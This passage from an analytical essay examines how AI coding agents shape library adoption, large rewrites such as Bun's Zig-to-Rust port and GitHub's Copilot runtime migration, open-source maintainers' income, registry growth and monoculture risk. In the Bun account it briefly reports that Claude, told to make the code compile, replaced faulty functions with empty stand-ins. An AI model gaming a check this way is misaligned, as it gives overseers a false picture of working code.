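Developers who used more AI tried more libraries that were new to them, but there was no clear rise in their use of libraries that nobody had used before, which is the kind of adoption that makers of a brand-new library need. The estimate for these never-used libraries is compatible with no rise or with a rise of a little over 1%.

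Daniotti and colleagues also repeated the published analysis with only the 5,000 most common libraries, to check whether AI was filling programs with obscure packages. The findings barely changed, so much of the extra experimentation took place among well-known libraries. For example, a web developer who asks an AI assistant for a first chart and receives Matplotlib code counts as experimenting, and Matplotlib gains another user. The findings also held when they sorted libraries into 124 broad categories, which suggests that developers were taking on new kinds of work more than swapping one library for a rival.

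The gains came almost entirely from senior developers. Newcomers to GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced developers, yet early-career developers showed no significant gain in output or exploration. People who know few alternatives are presumably the most likely to accept an assistant's default, and the data contain no evidence that AI broadened their choices.

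It is also unclear whether AI caused the change. Someone who starts an unfamiliar project may both ask an assistant for more help and need more new libraries, and the equation cannot separate the two. As a check, the 2025 version ran the same analysis on data up to 2021, when almost everything the classifier flagged was a false alarm. The effects were not significant, as expected. But the estimate for combinations new to the developer was 0.066, more than half the size of the main result, with a wide margin of error, so the check is only mildly reassuring. The data also end in December 2024, before agents became common, and cover only open-source Python.

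### TypeScript's rise

GitHub's language rankings give a broader view but less detail about cause. TypeScript is Microsoft's extension of JavaScript, in which programmers declare what kind of data each part of a program handles and a checker reports mismatches before the program runs. In August 2025 it became the most used language on GitHub by number of people contributing code. *GitHub’s 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends*, from It's FOSS, gives the growth over the year as 67% for TypeScript, 49% for Python and 25% for JavaScript.

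TypeScript had 2.63 million contributors on GitHub in 2025, about 42,000 more than Python, according to Linuxiac's *TypeScript Overtakes Python to Become GitHub's #1 Programming Language in 2025*. The growth rates imply that it had about 1.58 million a year earlier, behind both Python (1.74 million) and JavaScript (1.72 million). Within a year, TypeScript overtook two languages that had more users and presumably more code in the training data.

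GitHub credits AI with TypeScript's rise in the rankings. GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* argues that developers come to associate certain technologies with convenience and then keep choosing them. GitHub also describes type checking as a safety net for code that developers did not write themselves. The mechanism is plausible, since an agent can read the checker's error messages and correct its own work. But the rankings are evidence only that TypeScript rose as AI tools spread. GitHub also has an interest in the claim, because it sells Copilot and its owner, Microsoft, develops TypeScript.

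Other causes also contributed to TypeScript's rise. Linuxiac notes that it was already gaining in the previous year's report. Next.js offers it by default for new projects, so some developers used TypeScript because they chose that framework. Assistants could have added to this effect by choosing Next.js. In lab tests, however, models that were free to choose a language for short programs nearly always wrote Python. If models' default choices had driven the ranking, Python should have pulled ahead. A better test would compare the languages used in similar projects with and without agents, before and after agents arrived.

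TypeScript's success is also weak evidence that newcomers can displace incumbent libraries, because TypeScript programs can use JavaScript libraries from the same registry, npm. A team that moves from JavaScript to TypeScript can keep React and everything else it has installed.

### Measuring concentration

Individual developers can use a wider variety of libraries even as overall use becomes more concentrated. Suppose 70 of 100 developers use library A and the other 30 use library B. Assistants then lead 20 of the B users to try A as well, and five of the A users to try B. Twenty-five developers have tried a library new to them, but A now has 90 users and B has 35, so A's share of all use has risen from 70% to 72%.

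Earlier work on creative writing had found that AI made individual authors more inventive but their stories more alike. In the 2025 version of their study, Daniotti and colleagues argued that AI also increased the use of library combinations that were new to everyone in their data, so it expanded what programmers had tried collectively as well as individually. The discussion in the published article omits this argument. New combinations would not rule out entrenchment, because familiar libraries can be combined in new ways while their share of use grows.

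Counts of distinct libraries don't settle the question either, because they don't show how imports are distributed. If 1,000 imports are spread over 100 libraries, each library could appear ten times, or one could appear 901 times and the others once each. In Twist and Zhang's data, the ten most imported outside libraries account for roughly a fifth of such imports in TypeScript and JavaScript and more than a third in Python. Those shares describe one period and are reported without an earlier figure for comparison. The same is true of GitHub's finding that six languages accounted for nearly 80% of new repositories in 2025.

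A more suitable measure is the chance that two projects picked at random use the same library for the same job. With a 70/30 split, it is 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. With the 84/16 split that sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would produce, it is 73%. Neither Twist and Zhang nor Daniotti and colleagues calculated this for the periods before and after assistants arrived, so their studies can't show whether concentration has risen or fallen.

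Daniotti and colleagues' public data could help test whether heavy users of AI have converged on the same libraries more than light users have, because the data link each developer's libraries to an estimated AI share from 2019 onwards. The comparison would have to stay within one kind of project. If assistants lead many more people to build websites, React's share of all new software will rise even if web developers choose libraries exactly as before.

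## Rewriting the Bun runtime, and what agents do to switching costs

Even if assistants steer most new projects to a few tools, users are locked in only while switching takes more effort than it is worth, and coding agents can now do much of that work. This is the strongest argument against entrenchment because it holds however much assistants favour established tools. A team could accept Flask by default today and have an agent replace it next year.

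Developers long regarded rewriting a large program as a mistake. In 2000 the programmer Joel Spolsky called Netscape's decision to rewrite its browser from scratch the worst strategic error a software company can make (Engineer's Codex, 2026, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*). In 2026 several companies rewrote large programs, and two of them published what it cost.

### Eleven days from Zig to Rust

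Jarred Sumner wrote Bun, the JavaScript runtime that Anthropic now owns, in Zig, a language in which programmers have to write the instructions that release memory. If they forget one, the program leaks memory, and if the program uses memory it has already released, it can crash. Bun was especially prone to these faults because it mixed JavaScript's automatic memory management with manual management in its own code. Rust releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects most code that would use released memory.

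Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to translate it by hand, with no time to fix bugs or add features, and writes that Bun would never have done it. Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 and works at Anthropic, which owns both Bun and the model.

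Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data must stay in memory, which Rust code often has to state and Zig code does not. After a trial on three files, they translated all 1,448. One copy of Claude wrote each file, two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the new code, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Up to 64 copies worked at once.

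The compiler reported about 16,000 errors in the first full draft, and Sumner's workflow divided them among the agents. The agents then got Bun to start, and finally to pass its tests on six combinations of operating system and processor. When told to make the code compile, Claude had replaced some faulty functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner responded to such problems by changing the agents' instructions rather than repairing the code by hand.

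The tests made this possible because they were written in TypeScript and check what Bun does when it runs a program, so they worked on the Rust version unchanged. If Sumner's team had written them in Zig, the agents would have had to translate them too, and a mistake in a translated test might have hidden a bug in the Rust code. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests, which made about 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new code after 11 days, with every test passing and none deleted or skipped.

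The AI use up to that point would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year (an assumption, not Sumner's figure), the manual version would have cost $750,000, four to five times as much. That comparison leaves out Sumner's own time and the 11 rounds of security review that followed. The saving in calendar time was much larger.

By July, users and developers had found 19 faults the port had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one place, the Zig code added a file to a list inside a check. Rust drops that kind of check from released versions, so the file was never added and live page updates broke for some projects. Elsewhere, the agents left a placeholder of 64 where the original used 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to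 about 270,000, a limit some real projects exceeded. More than a million checks had missed both faults.

The new version also fixes 128 bugs present in the last Zig release, though some of those fixes came from later work by the team. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, and Willison found evidence of this in his own copy.

### GitHub's port of its Copilot runtime

GitHub took a slower route with the runtime behind its Copilot agents, the software that manages their sessions, tools and calls to models. The runtime was written in TypeScript and needed Node.js, a separate program that runs JavaScript. GitHub wanted it to run inside other programs, written in six languages. Stephen Toub, an engineer at GitHub's owner, Microsoft, describes the project in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026).

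| | Bun | Copilot agent runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Zig to Rust | TypeScript to Rust |
| Size in Rust | About 780,000 lines | Over 800,000 lines |
| Time taken | 11 days | About three and a half months |
| Cost of AI use | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Engineers' estimate without agents | Three people for about a year | A whole team for one or two years |
| How the new code arrived | One change of about a million lines | 128 pull requests |

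Sumner had translated everything at once to avoid writing temporary code that joined the two languages. Toub replaced one component at a time, and GitHub shipped 135 releases along the way, according to Engineer's Codex. The existing end-to-end tests ran against the new code throughout (Downie, 2026, *Making the migration affordable*).

GitHub promoted the port as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Toub put about three weeks of his own time into it, but Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that teammates connected the runtime to the other languages and reviewed the code. Nobody read all 800,000 lines. In GitHub's benchmarks, the Rust version ran 3 to 6 times faster as a separate program and 6 to 21 times faster inside another program.

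Both companies sell coding agents, and the engineers who led the ports also estimated how much work they would have taken by hand. Companies rarely publish accounts of rewrites they abandoned. Even the best agent failed about half of the library upgrades in Luo and colleagues' harder test. But Bun and Copilot are large programs in daily use, so at least some big migrations now take much less work.

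Easier migration can help incumbents as well as newcomers. Bun, a prominent project, left the niche language Zig for a more popular one. GitHub, however, moved away from the most used language on its own site, and Jaloza (2026) reports in *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* that Microsoft moved the runtime of another product, Copilot Cowork, from Python to Rust while it was live. When switching is easy, people can move to the tool they prefer. If they prefer the one that most others use, or that their assistant handles best, the incumbent gains.

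Frameworks have lost users this way too. Shopify is moving its mobile apps from React Native, which lets developers write one app for both iPhone and Android, to separate versions in Swift and Kotlin. Its apps used an old release of React Native, and Engineer's Codex argues that upgrading would already have been a small rewrite, which made a full rewrite look like less extra work. Six engineers rebuilt one of the apps in 12 weeks. React Native once mainly saved developers the work of maintaining two versions of an app, and agents reduce that work.

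### Checks against the original

A rewrite suits agents because the old program already defines the correct output. An agent can run the old and new versions on the same input, compare the results and try again until they match. A new product has no earlier version to compare against, so people have to judge it.

Good documentation and tests can also make a framework cheap to copy. In February 2026 one engineer at Cloudflare, which competes with Vercel in hosting, used Claude to build vinext, a replacement for Vercel's Next.js. The work took about a week and $1,100 of AI use, and vinext covered 94% of Next.js's functions, according to *AI-assisted codebase rewrite*, a wiki entry that summarises Cloudflare's account. A site that uses only those functions could switch to vinext without rewriting its own code, which would be even cheaper than having an agent translate it. But developers would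 still write code for the Next.js interface, much as makers of rival typewriters adopted QWERTY, so the interface would stay entrenched even as Vercel lost control of it.

Tests cover only what somebody thought to test. *What's in a codebase?* argues that a program's code is the most faithful specification of the product, because users and engineers deal with it every day. Some of the code's oddest lines may handle cases that nobody wrote down, and a customer may depend on one of them.

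### Switches that remain expensive

Many older systems have few tests, and the staff who knew their undocumented rules have left. About 200 billion lines of COBOL, a language from around 1960, still run banks and government systems while their original developers retire, according to GitHub, which sells Copilot for modernising such code. The average cost of a mainframe modernisation programme fell only from $9.1 million in 2024 to $7.2 million in 2025, or about 21%, according to *The Rewrite Is Cheap Now. Being Right Isn't* (2026). Those figures predate the models used for the Bun port, so the saving may be larger now.

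A Microsoft job advertisement set a goal of one engineer rewriting a million lines in a month. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, the software researcher Arie van Deursen called it dangerously naive to expect a few engineers to modernise multi-million-line systems in months. The Bun port beat the advertised pace, but Bun was smaller than those systems, its creator supervised the work, and its tests were unusually thorough.

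How well staff know the code also matters after a migration. Sumner chose a literal translation partly so that anyone who understood the Zig code would understand the Rust. A team that moves to a different framework has to learn new concepts or depend on agents to explain its own program.

Customers who switch platforms also have to move their data. If the gym owner's payment service stores members' cards, an agent can rewrite the code that charges them, but unless the old service agrees to transfer the card details, members must enter them again. A contract may commit a company to a minimum spend even if its code no longer uses the platform. Add-ons that other people wrote for the old platform may not work on the new one, and the company may have no right to translate them.

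Even small programs have people who depend on them. In 2017, Downie started moving DasBlog, a blogging program of about 40,000 lines, to a newer Microsoft framework. Old web addresses, readers' feeds, users' passwords and existing themes had to keep working. Downie thinks agents could have helped with much of this, but somebody would still have had to check the old behaviour.

Easy migration also depends on access to a strong model, so a company that relies on agents to escape one supplier becomes dependent on the model's provider. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that when its author met Sumner, Fable was unavailable because the US government had imposed export controls.

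### Writing the code instead of adopting a library

Agents also make it easier to avoid a library in the first place. Claude Code often did without one in Amplifying's tests, and more often with a newer model. Ding and Stevens (2026), in *Stdlib or Third-Party?*, studied how well replacements for libraries work. With help from language models, they wrote 44 Python modules that need only Python's standard library. Each is a single file that other programs can call the same way as the library it replaces. They gave the original and the replacement the same inputs and counted any difference in output as a failure.

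About two thirds of the modules took at most twice as long to run as the originals, and many were 5 to 115 times faster because they left out general-purpose machinery. The replacement for a library that retries failed operations had 36 times less overhead. Modules did badly where the original relied on compiled C code. The PNG module, for example, was 7 to 45 times slower than Pillow, the usual image library. Together the modules removed 88 indirect dependencies.

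Ding and Stevens wrote a replacement for BeautifulSoup, which every model in Twist and colleagues' test used for web scraping. They did not try to replace NumPy or PyTorch, whose value lies in fast compiled code. Small utilities may therefore lose users to custom code while the largest scientific libraries keep theirs.

The modules also took human effort. Simple ones worked after one or two attempts, but large ones needed a developer to design the structure first. A complete specification strongly predicted success. In an earlier benchmark, Commit0, models rewrote libraries in one pass without human help and passed about 80% of the tests for simple libraries but under 20% for medium ones. In *Agentic Dependency Transformations*, Kitada, Higo and Kula (2026) let an agent change the Flask framework's dependencies and call for independent checks of such work.

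In *You can build it, but should you?*, the cognitive scientist Todd Gureckis (2026) objects that code like this "breaks in a million small ways". Online experiments have to handle participants who press the back button, reload the page or lose their connection. A shared framework contains fixes for problems that appeared only after thousands of sessions. If each laboratory generates its own page, when one fixes a bug, the others still have it, and reviewers have to check unfamiliar code every time.

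Gureckis's argument holds even if agents do all the checking, since fixing a fault once still takes less work than fixing it in every copy. Testing a copy against the original, as Ding and Stevens do, partly addresses the objection, because the copy can inherit fixes the library already has. It will miss later fixes unless somebody keeps updating it. Ding and Stevens provide a command for updating, which makes their collection a kind of shared library again.

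Tests also miss some of the extra maintenance work. In one case from *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), an agent needed a function it had written for the previous task. It read the function, then rewrote the same logic instead of reusing it. Its solution passed every test but took 262 lines, compared with 68 in the reference solution, and left two versions of the same calculation to maintain.

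Gureckis adds that agents make it easier to contribute to shared tools, because they help with unfamiliar code, tests and documentation. The same reduction in effort could therefore strengthen popular libraries, if people use agents to improve them.

### When moving pays

Ignoring interest, a switch pays when

yearly benefit × years of use > migration cost

The numbers in this example are invented. A company runs its ticketing program on a hosted platform. A rival platform would save it $40,000 a year, and the company expects to use the program for four more years, so moving is worth $160,000.

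| | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting and testing the code | $600,000 | $60,000 |
| Moving data, retraining staff, ending the contract | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Total migration cost | $640,000 | $100,000 |
| Years needed to recover it | 16 | 2.5 |

Before agents, the company was right to stay. With agents, it would gain $60,000 by moving, so staying is now what Liebowitz and Margolis would call a remediable error, although neither platform has changed. Agents do not reduce the costs of data, training and the contract. If those came to $170,000, the company should stay even if the rewriting were free.

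Agents can also change the benefit of switching. If they work less well with the new platform, the company saves less each year. It may have less time to recover its costs, because an even better platform could appear next year. Cheaper switching makes a young product less risky to try, since a bad choice costs less to undo.

The same calculation limits what a platform can charge. If the two platforms were equally good, a customer with a migration cost of $640,000 would save money over four years by moving only if the current platform charged over $160,000 a year more than its rival. With a migration cost of $100,000, the limit is $25,000 a year. Customers who never move would benefit too, provided that the platform cannot tell them apart from those who would.

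## Tailwind CSS: more use, less income

People can only switch to a better tool if somebody builds and maintains one. Many makers of open-source software earn money or reputation when people visit their websites to read the documentation. A coding agent can use a library without its user ever visiting the website, so a tool can gain users while its maker loses income. The best-known example is Tailwind CSS, a framework for styling web pages.

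Tailwind is free. The company behind it sells extras, such as ready-made page designs, which people mostly discover while reading the documentation. In January 2026 its creator, Adam Wathan, reported that traffic to the documentation had fallen about 40% since early 2023 and that revenue was down close to 80%, although Tailwind was more popular than ever. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) compares these figures with npm data showing a steady rise in weekly downloads. If an agent styles the gym owner's booking page with Tailwind, npm records a download, but the gym owner never sees the documentation or the paid designs.

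Wathan gave the figures on GitHub, where a contributor had offered a version of the documentation for language models to read. He declined because fewer visits to the documentation would mean fewer people finding the paid products. The company had just laid off three of its four engineers. Vercel and Google became sponsors within days.

Tailwind's income fell by 80% while visits fell by 40%, so each remaining visit brought in only about a third as much as before (20% ÷ 60%), assuming that both falls cover the same period. One likely reason is that agents can also produce page designs, so fewer people need to buy them. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, cited in *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), 32% said their organisation had passed up at least one software purchase because coding agents let it make its own version. Free rivals may also have taken sales from Tailwind.

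Some other businesses that depend on web developers have shrunk too. Learner reports in the FT Weekend Magazine article *After the vibe-code revolution, who's going to pick up the garbage* that Josh Comeau, who sells programming courses, released a new one in 2026 and got a third of his usual enrolments.

The evidence on use is less precise than the revenue figure. Automated systems that build and test software can download a package again on every run, so downloads overstate the number of people using it. *ADK Arena* (2026), a comparison of toolkits for building agents, shows how far measures of popularity can diverge. MetaGPT had 67,500 GitHub stars and 42,000 downloads a month, while Anthropic's toolkit had 3,300 stars and 103.8 million downloads a month. Koren and colleagues also point to a fall in questions about Tailwind on Stack Overflow, but new questions have fallen across the whole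 site, from about 113,000 a month in 2022 to 986 in September 2026 by Malo and colleagues' count.

Still, Tailwind's place in new projects looks secure. OpenAI's web design guide recommends it, and in Amplifying's February tests Claude Code usually chose shadcn/ui, a set of interface components styled with Tailwind. A rival would have to displace these defaults, and its maker could expect even less income from documentation in the meantime.

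### A model of who writes open-source packages

Koren and colleagues built an economic model of what happens when many projects are in Tailwind's position. They adapted it from international trade theories in which firms of differing quality compete for customers.

Each user first picks a package. Better packages attract more users, but the best one doesn't get them all because people's needs differ. The number of users a package gets is proportional to q^σ, where q is its quality and σ measures how readily people swap one package for another. At the paper's preferred σ of 1.5, a package twice as good as another gets about 2.8 times as many users.

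The user then decides whether to work with that package directly or through an agent. The share who choose an agent is

v = ζ^θ / (1 + ζ^θ)

Here ζ is how productive it is to use a package through an agent compared with using it directly, and θ is how readily people switch between the two. If both are equally productive, half of users choose the agent. If θ is 3 and using the agent is a third more productive, 70% choose it.

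Developers, meanwhile, pay to build a package before they know how good it will be. Most results are ordinary and a few are excellent. One project in eight is more than twice as good as the minimum, and one in a thousand is more than ten times as good. Once developers know the quality, they publish only if

reward per user × number of users ≥ cost of publishing

Developers publish a package when the reward, which includes money, reputation and job offers, outweighs the work of packaging, documenting and maintaining it. Better packages get more users, so those below a certain quality are never published. People keep starting new projects until the reward from the average project only just justifies the work of building it. Developers also build on existing packages, so a good supply of them makes new ones easier to build.

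Agents make existing packages easier to use, which cuts the cost of building a new package by about 12% when 70% of users work through agents. But Koren and colleagues assume that under the traditional business model only direct users reward the developer, so the average reward per user falls by 70%.

Suppose at first that developers keep building as many projects as before. The quality cut-off for publishing a package is proportional to the cube root of (projects built × cost of publishing ÷ reward per user). With the reward at 30% of its old level, the cut-off rises by about 49%, and 70% of the packages that developers would otherwise have published stay private.

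Developers then respond to the lower reward by starting fewer projects. This reduces the competition for users, which brings the quality cut-off back down, eventually to about 5% below its original level. The paper's introduction describes a higher cut-off in the long run, but its formulas imply that the cut-off is higher only until the number of projects adjusts. The lasting loss is mostly in variety. The figures in the table come from the paper's formulas, with 70% agent use and the paper's preferred values.

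| Change from a world without agents | Only developers use agents | 70% of users also use agents, and only direct users reward developers |
|---|---|---|
| Projects started | +16% | −74% |
| Packages published | No change | −70% |
| Average quality of published packages | +5% | −5% |
| Value to users | +5% | −36% |

In the right-hand column, an agent makes each remaining package about 50% more useful, but having fewer packages to choose from cuts the value to users by more than half.

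### When the result reverses

The left-hand column shows a case where agents help. Developers use agents to build software while everyone else still visits projects directly, so building gets cheaper and the reward per user stays the same.

Agents can also help when their users bring in some income. At 70% agent use, the reward per user can fall by only 11% before developers start fewer projects than they did without agents. For the reward to stay within that limit, people who use a package through an agent would have to bring its maker 84% as much as direct users do. Koren and colleagues emphasise this figure, but their formulas also imply that users are no worse off until the reward has fallen by about 45%, because agents make up for the smaller choice of packages. Agent users would have to bring in only about 35% as much as direct users to avoid that larger fall. Under the model's assumptions,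 open source could therefore shrink considerably without harming its users.

The size of the loss also depends on how readily people switch. Users lose in the right-hand column only because θ is larger than σ, meaning that people switch more readily between two ways of using one package than between two packages. That ordering is reasonable, but the values are rough. Koren and colleagues took σ from a study of the American video game market from 1994 to 2002 and θ from experiments with coding assistants. They think software packages are less interchangeable than video games, which would make the loss larger.

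In this model, the user picks a package based on its quality and their own needs, and the agent only changes how the user works with it. The model therefore leaves out agents' default choices, which could favour incumbents. If agents rarely pick a newcomer's package, the newcomer gets fewer users as well as less income from each.

The model also holds the cost of publishing fixed, though the number of packages that developers publish is inversely proportional to it, so halving the cost would double the number. Agents probably make packages easier to prepare and document, but they can make them harder to maintain. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program cURL, said that 20% of the security reports it received in 2025 were worthless AI output. In January 2026 he stopped paying outsiders to find security flaws because of the flood of such reports. The same month, Steve Ruiz,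 the creator of tldraw, closed the project to outside code. Learner argues that newcomers used to learn a project by contributing and might one day help to run it, but someone who only points an agent at it may learn nothing.

### Downloads without engagement

Learner reports that Koren's team also ran experiments with six coding models and found that packages the models often recommended gained many downloads but not the engagement that usually sustains maintainers. The January 2026 version of the paper doesn't include this test, and Learner doesn't say how large the increases were or how the team made the comparison.

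The finding suggests that Tailwind's experience is common, but it has more than one possible explanation. The models may have brought the packages new users, or they may recommend packages that were already growing. If the packages were already growing, engagement would normally have grown too, so the gap does point to a change in how people use them. But the gap could also come from how engagement was measured. If the measure relied on Stack Overflow questions, for example, nearly every package would appear to be losing engagement. A stronger test would track a package's downloads before and after the release of a model that begins to recommend it, and compare them with downloads of similar packages that the model does not recommend.

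### New packages since agents arrived

In the model, developers start fewer projects in the long run, but so far the number of new packages has risen. Malo and colleagues collected more than ten years of monthly counts from PyPI, crates.io (Rust), RubyGems and Packagist (PHP). For npm, where Tailwind's downloads are counted, they report total downloads but not new packages.

They used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend line to the data and lets it jump or change slope at chosen dates. They fitted the line to the logarithm of each monthly count, so that its slope represents a growth rate, and allowed for seasonal patterns. The chosen dates are December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, and February 2025, when Anthropic previewed Claude Code.

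The two change columns below show how much the slope changed at each break, in log points per year, with standard errors in brackets. A change of +17.9 multiplies the yearly growth factor by about 1.2, so if the number of new packages in a registry had been growing 10% a year, it would then grow about 32% a year. The last column gives the best-fitting date for a second break among the months from August 2024 to August 2025.

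| Registry | New packages counted | Change at December 2022 | Further change at February 2025 | Best-fitting second break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | Those with a second release within 90 days | −15.5 (3.0) | +17.9 (3.8) | August 2024 |
| crates.io | Those with more than one version | −19.3 (2.4) | +119.6 (14.3) | August 2025 |
| RubyGems | Those still listed | +10.4 (1.8) | +84.9 (4.9) | May 2025 |
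| Packagist | Additions minus removals | −5.8 (2.2) | +55.1 (6.4) | August 2025 |

Growth in new packages sped up in all four registries after February 2025, but from different starting rates. In the unscreened data, the number of new PyPI packages grew by an average of 26% a year before ChatGPT's release, 1% between then and February 2025, and 23% afterwards, so Python has roughly returned to its old pace. The equivalent figures for crates.io are 39%, 19% and 123%, so its latest growth rate is about three times its rate before ChatGPT.

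The timing is weak evidence that agents were the cause. The best-fitting turning point for PyPI is six months before Claude Code appeared. For PyPI, crates.io and Packagist, it is also the first or last month that Malo and colleagues tried, so the real turning point may lie outside that range. On crates.io, the fitted line drops by about 24% in February 2025 before climbing steeply, as one would expect if the growth began later. Malo and colleagues list spam, changes in registry rules and changes in who develops software as other possible causes.

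Download growth also sped up after February 2025, by 59.8 log points a year on npm and 25.1 on PyPI. On npm, much of this made up for a slowdown of 41.2 points after ChatGPT's release. Agents and automated builds could account for many of the downloads, as in Tailwind's case.

*AI has taken over open source*, by the security company Socket, tries to exclude unused npm packages by counting only those with at least 100 weekly downloads. It groups packages by the month they were created and dates the change to January 2026. But a package created in 2019 and abandoned in 2023 has probably dropped out of this count, while one created last month has had no time to be abandoned, so the filter makes recent growth look larger than it was.

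These counts do not refute Koren and colleagues. Their model describes a long-run equilibrium, after maintainers have had time to give up, and counts of new packages mostly do not show which old ones have been abandoned. But even in the model's short-run case, the number of projects started rises while the number of packages published does not. The model leaves out the possibility that publishing has become easier, which could explain the difference.

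### Whether people use the new alternatives

A new package may be a rival to an established one, a small helper that one person wrote for one project, or an add-on for Tailwind, which would strengthen the incumbent. The registry counts do not distinguish these cases. Even in ordinary times, many published packages go unused. Koren and colleagues count about 840,000 JavaScript projects on npm, but only about 393,000 that any other project has ever depended on.

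AI tools also increase the amount of code more than the amount of finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 GitHub developers with and without AI tools. Together, three generations of tools increased commits by 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by only 30%. According to Malo and colleagues, the same study found more new applications in online marketplaces but no matching rise in total use.

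Malo and colleagues looked more closely at open-source alternatives to 12 commercial applications, including Notion (for notes) and Postman (for testing connections between programs). They found 575 candidates using an automatic screen, 191 of them dating from after February 2025. They call 575 an upper bound because keyword rules decided some of the matches. About 12 of every 100,000 new GitHub repositories in the latest year had descriptions calling them an "open source alternative", up from about 3 in 2022.

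Use has not risen to match. Malo and colleagues compared yearly installations through Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs. AppFlowy, an alternative to Notion, had only 2.4% as many installations as Notion. Bruno, an alternative to Postman, had 75,820 installations, 54% as many as Postman, but it came out before ChatGPT. Postman's own installations more than doubled between 2019 and 2026. Homebrew covers only some Mac users and does not record who pays.

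Newer alternatives also have fewer contributors. In a smaller sample, the median was 4 for those created since agents arrived and 167 for those created before ChatGPT. Older projects have had longer to attract contributors, so the difference does not show that the new ones will fail. But a company choosing a database for the next ten years might reasonably prefer one with 167 contributors over one with 4.

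These applications are also a different market from libraries, where the user is a developer or an agent. The closest evidence on libraries comes from Daniotti and colleagues, who found that heavier AI use came with more libraries new to the developer but no clear rise in libraries new to everybody. A direct measure would be the share of new projects that choose a library less than two years old for one job, such as drawing charts. If that share has stayed flat while the number of new charting libraries has tripled, each new library now has a smaller chance of being chosen.

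### Paying maintainers

Koren and colleagues propose that AI companies share subscription income with maintainers according to how often agents use each package, much as Spotify pays musicians. Agents already identify the packages they import, so the companies could collect the data cheaply, though they would have to agree on a scheme.

Such payments would help Tailwind, but they would also reward popularity. In *ADK Arena*'s comparison, the LangChain toolkit has 233 million downloads a month, more than the next four toolkits combined, and Anthropic's toolkit comes second. If payments followed downloads, most of the money would go to LangChain and some would go back to Anthropic, which sells a coding agent. Koren and colleagues suggest basing payments on audited records of what agents load, which would remove some of the distortion from automated builds, but the most popular packages would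 still receive the most. A fund that reserved part of the money for new packages would do more for competition, but someone would have to choose the recipients.

The alternative is income that does not depend on visits, such as company grants, corporate licences and paid staff time. In the model, if agent users contribute nothing, 84% of a project's income would have to come from such sources for as many projects to start as before. Koren and colleagues cite a 2024 survey estimating that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly as their employees' labour.

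Companies tend to support software they already rely on. Vercel and Google sponsored Tailwind after it had become a standard tool, and Anthropic bought Bun when Claude Code already depended on it. Large enterprises accounted for more than 69% of spending on open-source services in 2022, and they are unlikely to buy a support contract for a little-known library. The author of a new styling framework has no such customers yet and depends more on developers who read the documentation, ask questions and tell their colleagues.

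## Security when many projects share the same components

When thousands of projects use the same library, one fault in it can expose all of them. But more people look for faults in a popular library, and more users notice when it breaks. If coding assistants move projects onto fewer tools, a single fault can do more damage, though those tools may also be safer than what the projects' owners would have found or written themselves.

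Security researchers use the term "monoculture" for a group of systems that share a component and can therefore fail together. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a crop planted with a single variety.

### The argument over Windows

The best-known warning about monoculture in computing is *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report on Microsoft, whose Windows ran most personal computers at the time. Geer and colleagues argued that Microsoft's near-monopoly itself increased the risk, because one attack could disrupt critical infrastructure "in a single blow" (quoted in Windley, *The Cost of Principle*, 2003). They also warned that Microsoft could use fears about security to lock its users in further. The report recommended Apple and Linux computers for the same reason that farmers had planted new strains of cotton to fight the boll weevil, an insect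 that eats the crop, according to Route Fifty's *Microsoft and cotton* (2003). In *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope*, Geer writes that credit for the term "monoculture" probably belongs to the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest, who used it in 1997.

The report's sponsor was a trade association whose members included Microsoft's competitors. Geer's employer, the security firm @Stake, said it had not approved the report, and Geer left the company. Those facts are a reason to read the report carefully, but they don't show that its argument is wrong.

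The security engineer Marcus Ranum tried to rebut the argument, and in 2010 Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the report, conceded several points. Two computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, firewalls and updates, so real attacks affect only some of them. Diversity also costs money and requires expertise, and one system that experts have secured may be safer than two that nobody on the staff knows well. A company that runs two systems gains little variety, and an attacker can get in through a fault in either one.

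The last point applies to a single company's network. Assistants affect thousands of separate projects, most of which use one framework each, so diversity among those projects doesn't give attackers a second way into any of them. The point about expertise applies better to separate projects, since ten frameworks need ten sets of maintainers.

In March 2006 Microsoft announced a way to add some diversity without losing customers. Windows Vista would scramble the arrangement of its code, so that an attack that worked on one computer might fail on the next. Geer felt vindicated but maintained that the risks of the monoculture were unchanged, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Scrambling helps mainly against attacks that depend on where things sit in memory. It does not fix a missing permission check, because every copy has the same flaw.

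### Equal average losses, different worst years

Suppose 1,000 applications all use one framework, which has a 1% chance each year of a critical flaw that lets attackers into every application built on it. On average, 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 applications are exposed each year. If the applications are instead spread over ten frameworks, with 100 on each, and each framework has its own 1% chance of such a flaw, the average is still 10 × 0.01 × 100 = 10.

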